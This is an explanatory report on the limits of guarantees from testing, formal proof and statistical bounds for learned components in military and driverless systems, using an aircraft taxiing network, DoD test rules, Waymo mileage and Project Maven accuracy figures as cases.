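# What testing, formal proof and statistical bounds can guarantee about learned systems beyond tested conditions

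## What a guarantee about a learned system says

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers build by fitting its behavior to data instead of programming it by hand. Most learned components today are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Armed forces want such components in aircraft, vehicles and vessels, largely because handwritten programs work poorly on camera images. Before relying on one, they would like a guarantee, which is a claim about the component's future behavior together with the evidence for that claim.

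Engineers have three main ways of producing a guarantee. Operational testing puts the complete system through realistic trials and counts the failures. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually by computer, that a precise requirement holds for every input in a stated set. Statistical bounds, such as conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes bounds, use a sample of data to set an upper limit on the error rate. Each method works from a finite sample or a finite description of the world, but real use keeps producing situations outside both. How far a guarantee extends to those situations depends on its exact terms.

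### Why defense bodies wanted more than testing

US defense officials looked beyond testing because testing alone seemed to take too much time and money for autonomous systems. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for researchers seeking funds from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and 6 billion dollars. He also quoted a 2015 Pentagon strategy report that called testing every state and every range of inputs "an unachievable goal". Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA (2017) held in its program announcement that simulation gives very little confidence about rare events with grave consequences. Existing safety standards were little help because they were written for systems that have a human operator and stop learning once they enter service.

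DARPA announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017. Its aim, as DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page defines it, was "continual assurance": engineers establish safety and correct function provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that judgment in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Neema's briefing accordingly labeled the proofs, simulations and tests of learned systems "conditional evidence", and it gave some teams the job of building monitors to check the conditions during use. Other teams were to combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions. The schedule ran from 2018 to 2022 in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. worked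 with Boeing on an aircraft, HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle center on a light off-road vehicle, and Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle. Collins Aerospace had Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota as partners, and SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* page records a further project on trustworthy and attack-resistant AI. (A later DARPA program, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees for newer systems such as large language models.)

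### The taxiing network

Boeing contributed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a runway or taxiway without a pilot (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). A forward-facing camera on the right wing photographs the pavement. From each photograph, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance in meters between the aircraft and the centerline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line. A handwritten controller turns those estimates into a steering angle. The plane moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Engineers call this a closed loop because the network, vehicle and environment affect one another over time, so a wrong estimate changes what the camera photographs next.

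Each color photograph measures 360 by 200 pixels. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, report that the network has roughly 100 layers and more than two million adjustable weights. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, report 24 layers, so the two groups may have had different versions. On 11,108 images from Boeing, the second group measured average errors of 1.185 meters in offset and 7.86 degrees in heading.

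Other researchers have built their own networks for the same task, and a result for one does not apply to another. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a very small network, with 32 units in its hidden layers, on images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. They kept it small partly so that a verification program could handle it quickly. The task is still a standard problem in verification research, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it alongside emergency braking.

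An engineer can print every weight of such a network and compute its exact output for any given image, but cannot test every image it might later receive. At 360 by 200 pixels, with three color values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits.

Reading the weights does not help much either. Certifiers of ordinary aviation software tie each requirement to particular lines of code and check that no code is left over. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this fails for neural networks because their function is encoded in a large set of parameters. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that nobody can map the parameters of the intermediate layers to requirements. In the taxiing network, for example, no single weight corresponds to ignoring the shadow.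 Engineers may know every weight, but the network is still effectively "a black box to a human user", as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) puts it.

Some researchers have tried to recover such meanings from the activity of the neurons. In the replication study *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), rules based on this activity inferred whether a taxiway image showed a shadow, skid marks or no centerline. On test images, the shadow rule was right every time it reported a shadow. The rule for "no skid marks" was wrong every time, probably because the test set contained very few such images. On the training images, the rule for a missing centerline found only 40% of the cases. Even a perfect rule would not show how far off the position estimate is when a shadow appears.

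Fremont and colleagues found the shadow problem by running the system in a flight simulator. Boeing had given the Berkeley team the network without describing its training images. Tracking was poor between 2 and 3 p.m. under clear skies, although the runway was clearly visible. The team noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimates, and every failure they had found disappeared, so the network was at fault.

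### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee therefore has to rest on something other than reading the weights. Any guarantee has four parts: a property, the set or distribution of cases it covers, assumptions, and a confidence level.

The property is what must be true of the system's output or behavior, and a specification is a property stated precisely enough for a program to check. The taxiing aircraft has several specifications. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. For runs that began up to 8 meters off the line, Fremont and colleagues relaxed this to require that the plane come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. Asaadi and colleagues used a limit of 2 meters, and Păsăreanu and colleagues used 8 meters (the edge of the taxiway) and a heading error of at most 35 degrees. A guarantee that the plane stays within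 8 meters does not show that it stays within 1.5. It also matters whether the property concerns the network's estimate or the aircraft's path. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists a malfunctioning controller and obscured centerline markings as separate causes of the same hazard, and a guarantee about the estimates alone would not cover the controller malfunction.

A guarantee also specifies the range of cases to which the property applies. The range may be a set, such as every starting position within 10 meters of the centerline, or a distribution, which also fixes how often each case occurs. Fremont and colleagues, for example, drew cases at random from a distribution in which every time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. was equally likely, rain had a one-in-three chance, and the plane was placed up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline. The deployment distribution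 is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use, at the airfields where the aircraft operates. If it differs from the distribution behind the data, statisticians call the difference a distribution shift.

The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the claim. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not change over time and that their test images are independent draws from it. Results from a simulator also depend on the simulated images and motion being close enough to the real ones.

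The confidence level allows for luck in the sample. Suppose a team simulates 4,000 taxi runs and the plane meets the requirement in 55.2% of them. Another 4,000 runs from the same recipe would give a slightly different percentage. At a 95% confidence level, a standard formula gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points on either side. If many teams each simulated 4,000 runs and computed a margin this way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true success rate for that recipe. The 95% describes the reliability of this procedure, not the chance that the plane stays near the line, which is estimated at about 55% here.

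### One guarantee of each kind

The guarantee from testing comes from Fremont and colleagues, who tested the original taxiing network in more than 4,000 simulated 30-second runs, with position, time and weather drawn at random as described above. The network met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

A proof about a network that takes images as input must specify which images it covers, and nobody can define in pixels the set of all pictures that look like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a second network, a generator, trained to produce a runway image from the plane's position and heading and two further numbers that represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centerline fall. The paper proves that, with the small taxiing network in control,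 an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce when those two numbers are within set limits.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) give the statistical guarantee in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They used a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft and divided its possible positions and headings into 15 classes. Their version of the network outputs a set of classes instead of one. The set has at least a 95% probability of containing the true class for a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images (the labeled images they used to decide how large the sets must be).

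| | Tested | Proven | Statistically bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Within 1.5 m of the centerline after at most 10 s | Reaches a region near the center within 16 s and stays | Output set contains the true class |
| Cases covered | Distribution: random position, time and weather in a simulator | Set: every start on the runway with heading error under 10°, every image from the generator | Distribution: images from random positions on a simulated taxiway |
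| Main assumptions | Runs are independent draws; simulator resembles the airfield | Equations of motion are right; generator covers what the camera will show | New image and calibration images are exchangeable |
| Confidence level | 95%, for a range of about 1.5 points around 55.2% | None: the proof holds or it does not | No separate level: the 95% already averages over the draw of calibration images |

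The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. The 95% in the last column is the coverage, the probability that a prediction set contains the true answer, and the user chooses it. Scarbro and colleagues also tried 99% and 99.5%, which produced larger sets.

### Five steps beyond a test

The tested conditions are the combinations of input, environment and use that somebody sampled, in a test or in calibration data. Real use can differ from them in five ways, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe.

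The mildest case is *a new sample from the same source*. Run 4,001 from the recipe of Fremont and colleagues will have a time of day and a starting position that no earlier run had, but the recipe is unchanged. At an airfield, this would be another ordinary taxi run on a day like the test days, provided the team didn't favor good weather when choosing them.

With *a changed mix*, the same kinds of situation occur in different proportions. Fremont and colleagues found that the original network worked well in the late morning but consistently failed to track the centerline in the early morning. If its success rates were 90% in the late morning and 10% in the early morning (invented figures), a test with runs divided evenly between the two would measure 50% success. A squadron using the same network on the same runway, but doing nine tenths of its taxiing in the early morning, would get 18%.

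*A new condition inside the operating envelope* is one that the designers meant the system to handle but nobody sampled. The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions for use. Asaadi and colleagues drew their simulated images from clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. If the envelope were "daylight, clear or overcast", a clear afternoon at 4 p.m. would lie inside it, but no image would represent it, and by that hour the plane's shadow appears in the camera's view. Tests can also miss a location. About 1,450 meters down the runway that Fremont and colleagues used, another runway crosses it, and both the centerline and the edge markings disappear from view. The original network steered the plane off the pavement there, and a test on only the first kilometer would have missed this failure.

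*An unlisted condition* is a situation that nobody included in the envelope, the specification or the data. Fremont and colleagues varied six quantities in their search: three for the plane's starting position and orientation, and one each for cloud type, rain and time of day. They also considered a tire mark on the runway, but dropped it after simulations showed that its effect was negligible. The six quantities don't cover firefighting foam over the centerline or a mat over a freshly repaired bomb crater, and such conditions can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them.

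The last case is *an environment or opponent that reacts to the system*. Even without an opponent, the aircraft's steering determines which pictures come next. Scarbro and colleagues took their calibration images with the robot at random positions, then added a shield, a component that blocks any action that would be unsafe for some class in the predicted set. The shield changes how often the robot visits each position, so its images no longer follow the calibration distribution. They suggest collecting new calibration data under the shielded controller, recomputing the sets and repeating, but leave this to future work. An opponent could also change the images deliberately. Julian and colleagues searched by computer for sequences of small pixel disturbances that would lead the small network to steer the aircraft off the runway. Somebody at an airfield could do the same more crudely by painting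 a false line, watching where the plane goes and then moving the line. Neema's briefing included opponents in the program's goal, which was to guarantee safety properties "in adversarial environments".

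## Operational testing and what a finite number of trials supports

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation writes the rules for operational tests and oversees the tests for the most important programs. In December 2024 the office issued rules for systems that contain AI. They specify what to examine but not how many trials are enough.

### The Pentagon's test procedure

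The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) focuses on components that learn from labeled examples, as the taxiing network did. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures for them mature. A drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning may still undergo an operational test, but the manual's procedures don't apply to it.

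The procedure starts with four sets of data. Developers fit the weights on a training set, tune the design on a validation set, and share a third set, the test set, with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves, and no example in it may appear in the other three. They withhold it because developers who can see the test examples may adjust the system, deliberately or not, until it passes only on those examples. The testers also get access to the training data and the trained model. The Berkeley team that studied the taxiing network had no description of its training images, so they couldn't tell in advance which conditions were new to the network.

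The independent set must include out-of-distribution samples, which are examples from outside the range of the training data. For a taxiing network trained on clear mornings, these could be photographs taken at dusk. The set must also allow for false or corrupted inputs, may contain synthetic data, and should grow over time. Out-of-distribution samples extend the tested conditions, but only to those the testers thought to include. Photographs taken at dusk show how the network handles dusk and hint at how it copes with novelty in general. But a good score on them gives no failure rate for firefighting foam, because foam may be harder for the network than dusk.

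Testers must also define criteria for when a test is adequate. The Department of Defense manual gives as example measures how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment, including whether they contain the combinations of features found there. Combinations are easy to miss. A data set of clear mornings and overcast afternoons, for example, has no clear afternoons, which is when the plane's shadow falls across the taxiing network's picture. The manual sets no threshold for either measure and no minimum number of trials. The second measure requires knowledge of the operational environment, and for a future war testers have to rely on planning scenarios.

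For infrequent and dangerous conditions, the test plan must include simulation and a strategy for checking that the simulator is faithful. Testers then have to set out the range of conditions in which the system will operate, gather evidence about it, and give a "rationale for system performance across the full space". They need a rationale because tests can sample only part of that space, and they must argue from the evidence how the system will perform in the rest.

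After a system is fielded, testers must still help to detect drift in the incoming data and support safeguards such as automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version of the model. This may not always happen in practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. Officials from three of the ten answered that they "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

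### Autonomous weapons and a directive under revision

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets additional rules for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as an unarmed aircraft that taxis itself. For the weapons it covers, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that they work as anticipated in realistic environments and against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. A weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask the operator.

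Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised defensive systems that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The officials must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they reviewed before. The Department of Defense thus treats evidence from one environment as insufficient for a very different one. However, it doesn't quantify "sufficient confidence", and it defines minimizing failures as reducing them to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives".

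The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, which puts the deadline at September 3. A week after the order, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with the concern that a rapid revision could compress testing. No revised directive seems to have appeared by late October, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. The manual also seems to be in force, but its future is less clear because the White House gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods could change the manual without becoming public.

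The same memorandum requires military AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A test plan built around the intended use would leave out those conditions.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, a run of 59 successes would happen only 4.8% of the time. A team that has seen 59 clean trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at a 95% confidence level. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the general rule:

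upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about ten times as many trials. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the same bound by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
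|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At ten taxi runs a day, the 2,995 clean runs would take about 300 days. The network also has to stay the same throughout. If engineers retrain it after a failure, they have a new network, and the earlier successful runs tested only the old one.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. Ten taxi runs on one clear morning share the same sun and pavement and have similar shadows. If runs on the same day always succeed or fail together, then 60 clean runs spread over six days count as only six trials, and the upper bound is 39% instead of 4.9%. Real runs would fall somewhere between these extremes. A report of 60 successes means little without the number of days, sites and crews they came from.

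Simulation can easily supply thousands of runs, but 2,995 simulated runs without a failure bound the failure rate only in the simulator, at below 0.1% with 95% confidence. To apply that bound to the airfield, engineers need to know how often a simulated run and its real counterpart end differently, which they could estimate by flying matched pairs. If 149 pairs all agree, the disagreement rate is below 2% at 95% confidence. A real run can fail only if its simulated counterpart fails or the two disagree, so the real failure rate is at most 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%, at 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. Millions more simulated runs would barely lower this figure, because the 2% comes from the 149 real runs. The figure holds only for the kinds of run that the pairs sampled.

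### When the mix changes

The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose a test team makes 200 taxi runs by day and 10 in night rain, and all of them succeed. Pooling the 210 runs gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the failure rate, which is correct for a squadron that does about 95% of its taxiing by day and 5% in night rain.

Suppose the squadron moves to a base where half its taxiing takes place in night rain. If the network failed in a quarter of night-rain runs, all 10 test runs in that condition would still succeed about one time in eighteen. The team therefore needs a separate bound for each condition. To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, it can compute each at 97.5%, which allows each a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The formula becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which gives 1.8% for daytime and 30.8% for night rain. Weighting each by half gives an overall bound of about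 16%, more than ten times higher than before the move, although the network is the same and no run has failed.

Had the team drawn its 210 runs at random from the half-and-half mix, 1.4% would have been the right figure for the new base. The number of trials was therefore less of a problem than where the team spent them. A team that doesn't know the future mix can test each condition heavily enough to support its own bound, and then anyone can recompute the total for any proportions. (Reweighting calibration data serves a similar purpose for conformal bounds.)

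If a condition has no trials, the data can't bound its failure rate below 100%, because zero trials always produce zero failures, whatever the rate. For example, snow might make up 5% of the taxiing at a base where nobody tested in snow. If 200 daytime runs without a failure bound the failure rate for the other 95% at 1.5%, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1.5% + 5%, or about 6.4%, and more daytime runs can't bring it below 5%.

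Most people would consider a 100% failure rate in snow unlikely, and they may well be right. But they would be relying on knowledge of cameras and pavement or experience with similar networks, not on the trials.

### Very low failure rates

For systems whose failure kills people, the number of trials needed becomes too large to run. Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures of critical flight systems to be "extremely improbable", commonly read as fewer than one per billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers about handwritten software argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate. Neither argument depends on how engineers produced the software, so both also apply to learned components.

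*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with ten thousand copies running day and night, the first failure would be expected after about 114 years.

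They also showed that engineers cannot avoid this problem by having separate teams write several programs, each with a reliability that testing can confirm, and letting the programs vote. Engineers could infer the combination's tiny failure rate only if the programs failed independently. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, and demonstrating independence at the required level takes as much testing as the original claim.

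Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. In their analysis, an assessor who starts out essentially ignorant and sees t hours without failure should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is therefore one half. Raising that probability to 99% would take 99,000 failure-free hours.

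A stronger starting belief that a system is reliable reduces the amount of testing needed. But when the reliability target is far beyond what testing can show, nearly all of the confidence has to come from that starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini did not think good development practice, experience with similar products, formal proof or any other kind of evidence could justify a belief that strong.

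Both authors later worked on a more constructive reply, called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors usually know something before testing begins, but can't honestly supply a full probability curve for the failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked them for a limited statement instead, then assumed the least favorable curve that agrees with it. Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues (2019) applied a variant to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

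Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before any trial, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs. They want 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. The least favorable curve puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000, where the system is as bad as the belief allows, and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where it narrowly misses the target and is hardest to catch. After n clean runs the confidence in the target is at least

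0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% at 830 runs, against 2,995 for the plain formula. (The two 95% figures differ in kind, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this system and the other describes how often a procedure gives a correct bound.)

The saving in test runs depends heavily on the initial 90% belief. Assessors who begin at 50% need 3,270 clean runs, and if only 50% was justified, 830 clean runs support a confidence of only 68%. For handwritten software, an assessor might base the belief on a proof of the code or on years of service by a closely related version. It's hard to see what would justify it for the taxiing network, because engineers cannot interpret its weights. The belief also has to apply to the conditions of use. A belief based on experience at sunny airfields does not support a claim about taxiing in rain at night.

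### Miles without a driver

Road traffic has produced by far the largest trial of learned components in public view. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers, who in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. The 11 billion miles in Neema's DARPA briefing come from the same study and are the distance needed to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

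Driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach in 2016 but no longer does. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 96 million miles with no one at the wheel through June 2025 and 127 million through September. At that rate of 31 million miles a quarter, its total would pass 275 million by the end of 2026, or sooner if the service has kept growing.

Those miles don't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because the fleet's record includes deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco struck a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. This counts as a failure if the property is "no fatal crash involving the car", but not if it is "no fatal crash that the car causes". Counting one death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The cars' software also changed over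 those years, so adding the miles together assumes that no update made the cars less safe.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, found significantly fewer crashes with injuries over those driverless miles than in human driving in the same cities and on the same types of road. It left out deaths as a separate outcome because the mileage was too small for a meaningful test.

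This is good evidence about ordinary driving in the places where the fleet operates, chiefly Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Texas. A sizable share of those miles was driven on dry, sunny streets and very few were driven in snow, so they can't bound the crash rate in Minneapolis in January, just as 200 daytime runs can't bound the failure rate in night rain. Armies also can't accumulate the relevant miles in advance. A taxi fleet gathers its evidence in the same cities where it will carry passengers next month, but a military system may spend years on test ranges and then go to war somewhere else.

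### Filling the gaps between tested points

Testing every condition separately soon becomes impractical. Fremont and colleagues varied six quantities for the taxiing network. Even three settings for each would give 729 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 5% for each combination would take 59 runs without a failure, or 43,011 runs in total.

Test planners therefore use designed experiments, in which they vary several factors at once in a planned pattern and fit a statistical model to the results. For example, a test might have three factors with two settings each: morning or afternoon, clear or overcast, and dry or wet. Ten runs in each of the eight combinations make 80 runs, and all 80 help to measure the effect of every factor, because each setting appears in 40 of them. A team that changed one factor at a time from a single baseline could divide 80 runs among four conditions, but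 each comparison would then use only 20 runs per setting. With more factors, planners run only a chosen fraction of the combinations and use the model to estimate results for the rest.

Estimating performance in untested conditions requires assumptions, usually that the effects of different factors add up. Suppose the taxiing network succeeds in 90% of runs on clear mornings, overcast mornings and overcast afternoons (invented figures), and nobody tests clear afternoons. Changing the sky made no difference in the morning, and changing the time made none under clouds, so a model that adds the two effects predicts 90% for clear afternoons. But the plane's shadow appears in the image only when the sun is out at the right time of day, so the true figure could be 30%. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a test design can detect it only if it includes the combination in question.

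Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense lists among its recommended methods, addresses this by including every pair or triple of settings in at least one run. For six factors with three settings each, as few as 12 runs can cover all pairs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failure reports from several kinds of conventional software and found no failure that required more than six conditions to coincide. It is an open question whether failures in learned components also depend on so few conditions, since their inputs are images with hundreds of thousands of values instead of a few settings.

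For continuous factors such as time of day, planners assume that the failure rate or error varies smoothly, without jumps between neighboring points. Suppose the network's offset estimate is wrong by 0.5 meters at 9 a.m. and by 0.7 meters at 1 p.m. If the error can change by at most 0.1 meters per hour, it can't exceed 0.8 meters at any time in between. If it can change by 1 meter per hour, it could reach 2.6 meters shortly after 11 a.m. Both limits are consistent with the two measurements, so the measurements don't determine which is right. More closely spaced measurements narrow the range of possible errors, but only in proportion to the spacing.

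The taxiing network gives reason to doubt that performance changes smoothly between test points. Its performance fell once the shadow appeared, and it left the pavement at the runway crossing, about 1,450 meters along. Runs at 1,000 and 2,000 meters could both have gone well, and a smooth curve through them would have predicted success in between. Testers who knew that shadows and runway crossings mattered would have put test points there. Designed experiments work best when testers already know roughly where behavior changes. With a learned component they often don't, which is one way systems pass their tests and then fail in the field.

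Testers can reduce the risk by holding back some runs and checking the model's predictions against them. They can also search for failures, as the Berkeley team did. A failed check shows that the assumption is wrong, while a successful one supports it near the points checked. Outside the tested range, a fitted curve's predictions depend wholly on its assumed shape. A model fitted to runs between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. will produce a number for 6 p.m., but there are no runs after 2 p.m. to constrain it.

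### Fewer people to check the argument

The Pentagon has cut the office that judges whether a test plan's conditions, assumptions and simulations are good enough. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop "non-statutory or redundant functions" at once and reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found functions that the law did not require and that got in the way of fielding weapons quickly, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

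GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The remaining officers told the auditors that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. These are the opinions of people whose office had just shrunk, and the auditors did not report a particular weapon that had reached troops with such a shortfall. But a weak assumption about untested conditions is a shortfall that takes expertise to notice, because the test results themselves look fine.

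The testing rules had gaps before the cuts took effect. GAO found the department's test policies "not fully consistent" with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Pressure to move faster has grown since, partly through a rule to deploy new AI models within 30 days of release. People GAO interviewed also worried that the military services could avoid some operational tests by using a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In June 2026, after questions from Congress, the testing office was still analyzing whether its staff matched its workload.

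## Measured performance outside the tested conditions

Any prediction about an untested condition rests on an assumption, and two kinds of record show how well such assumptions have held up. Field cases are public accounts of systems tried or used in new conditions. Controlled comparisons score the same model on two labeled data sets that differ in a known way. Field cases are closer to military use, but they usually leave out the details needed to calculate a failure rate.

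### A target classifier at a new angle

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program, as first reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that on the second sensor's data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

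A classifier computes its confidence score from the same weights as its answer. Engineers can check on held-out images that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but this check covers only images like the held-out ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of computing confidence and found that all of them became less reliable as the data moved further from the training data. An operator who saw only a 90% confidence score would have had no warning of this, so some engineers add separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

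The account gives no accuracy figure for the original sensor, so nobody can calculate the size of the drop. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Simpson also did not say how many images the test used. If the program got 5 of 20 right, a 95% confidence range for its accuracy would run from 9% to 49%. With 250 right out of 1,000, the range would be 22% to 28%.

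The story comes from Simpson's spoken remarks, and no test report seems to be public. Military Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test.

### Project Maven away from the desert

Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017, trains networks to find people, vehicles and weapons in drone and satellite images. In early 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. The summary *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats both numbers and adds that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments.

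The best-known figure, 30% "on a snowy day", is harder to trace. Sputnik International (2024), a Russian state outlet with an interest in belittling an American system, quotes it from Bloomberg. The quotation is probably accurate, since The Economist's review of Manson's later book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), also mentions that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow. But the 60% is a general figure, not one for clear weather, so comparing it with the 30% does not isolate the effect of snow. The accounts also give no snow figure for the soldiers, who may have done worse too.

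According to the review of the book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% on the same task in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Jungle is a new condition for a network trained mainly on desert images, and a commander who relied on the Afghan figure there would have expected more than twice the success rate he got.

Other Maven figures conflict, partly because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of the same book, reports that more than half of the detections in early use in Somalia were wrong. Both can be true, because a network can find most of the vehicles and still produce many wrong detections. If a drone video shows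 ten vehicles and the network finds eight but also marks twelve rocks as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and 60% of its detections are wrong. In Ukraine, long after its introduction there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it assessed.

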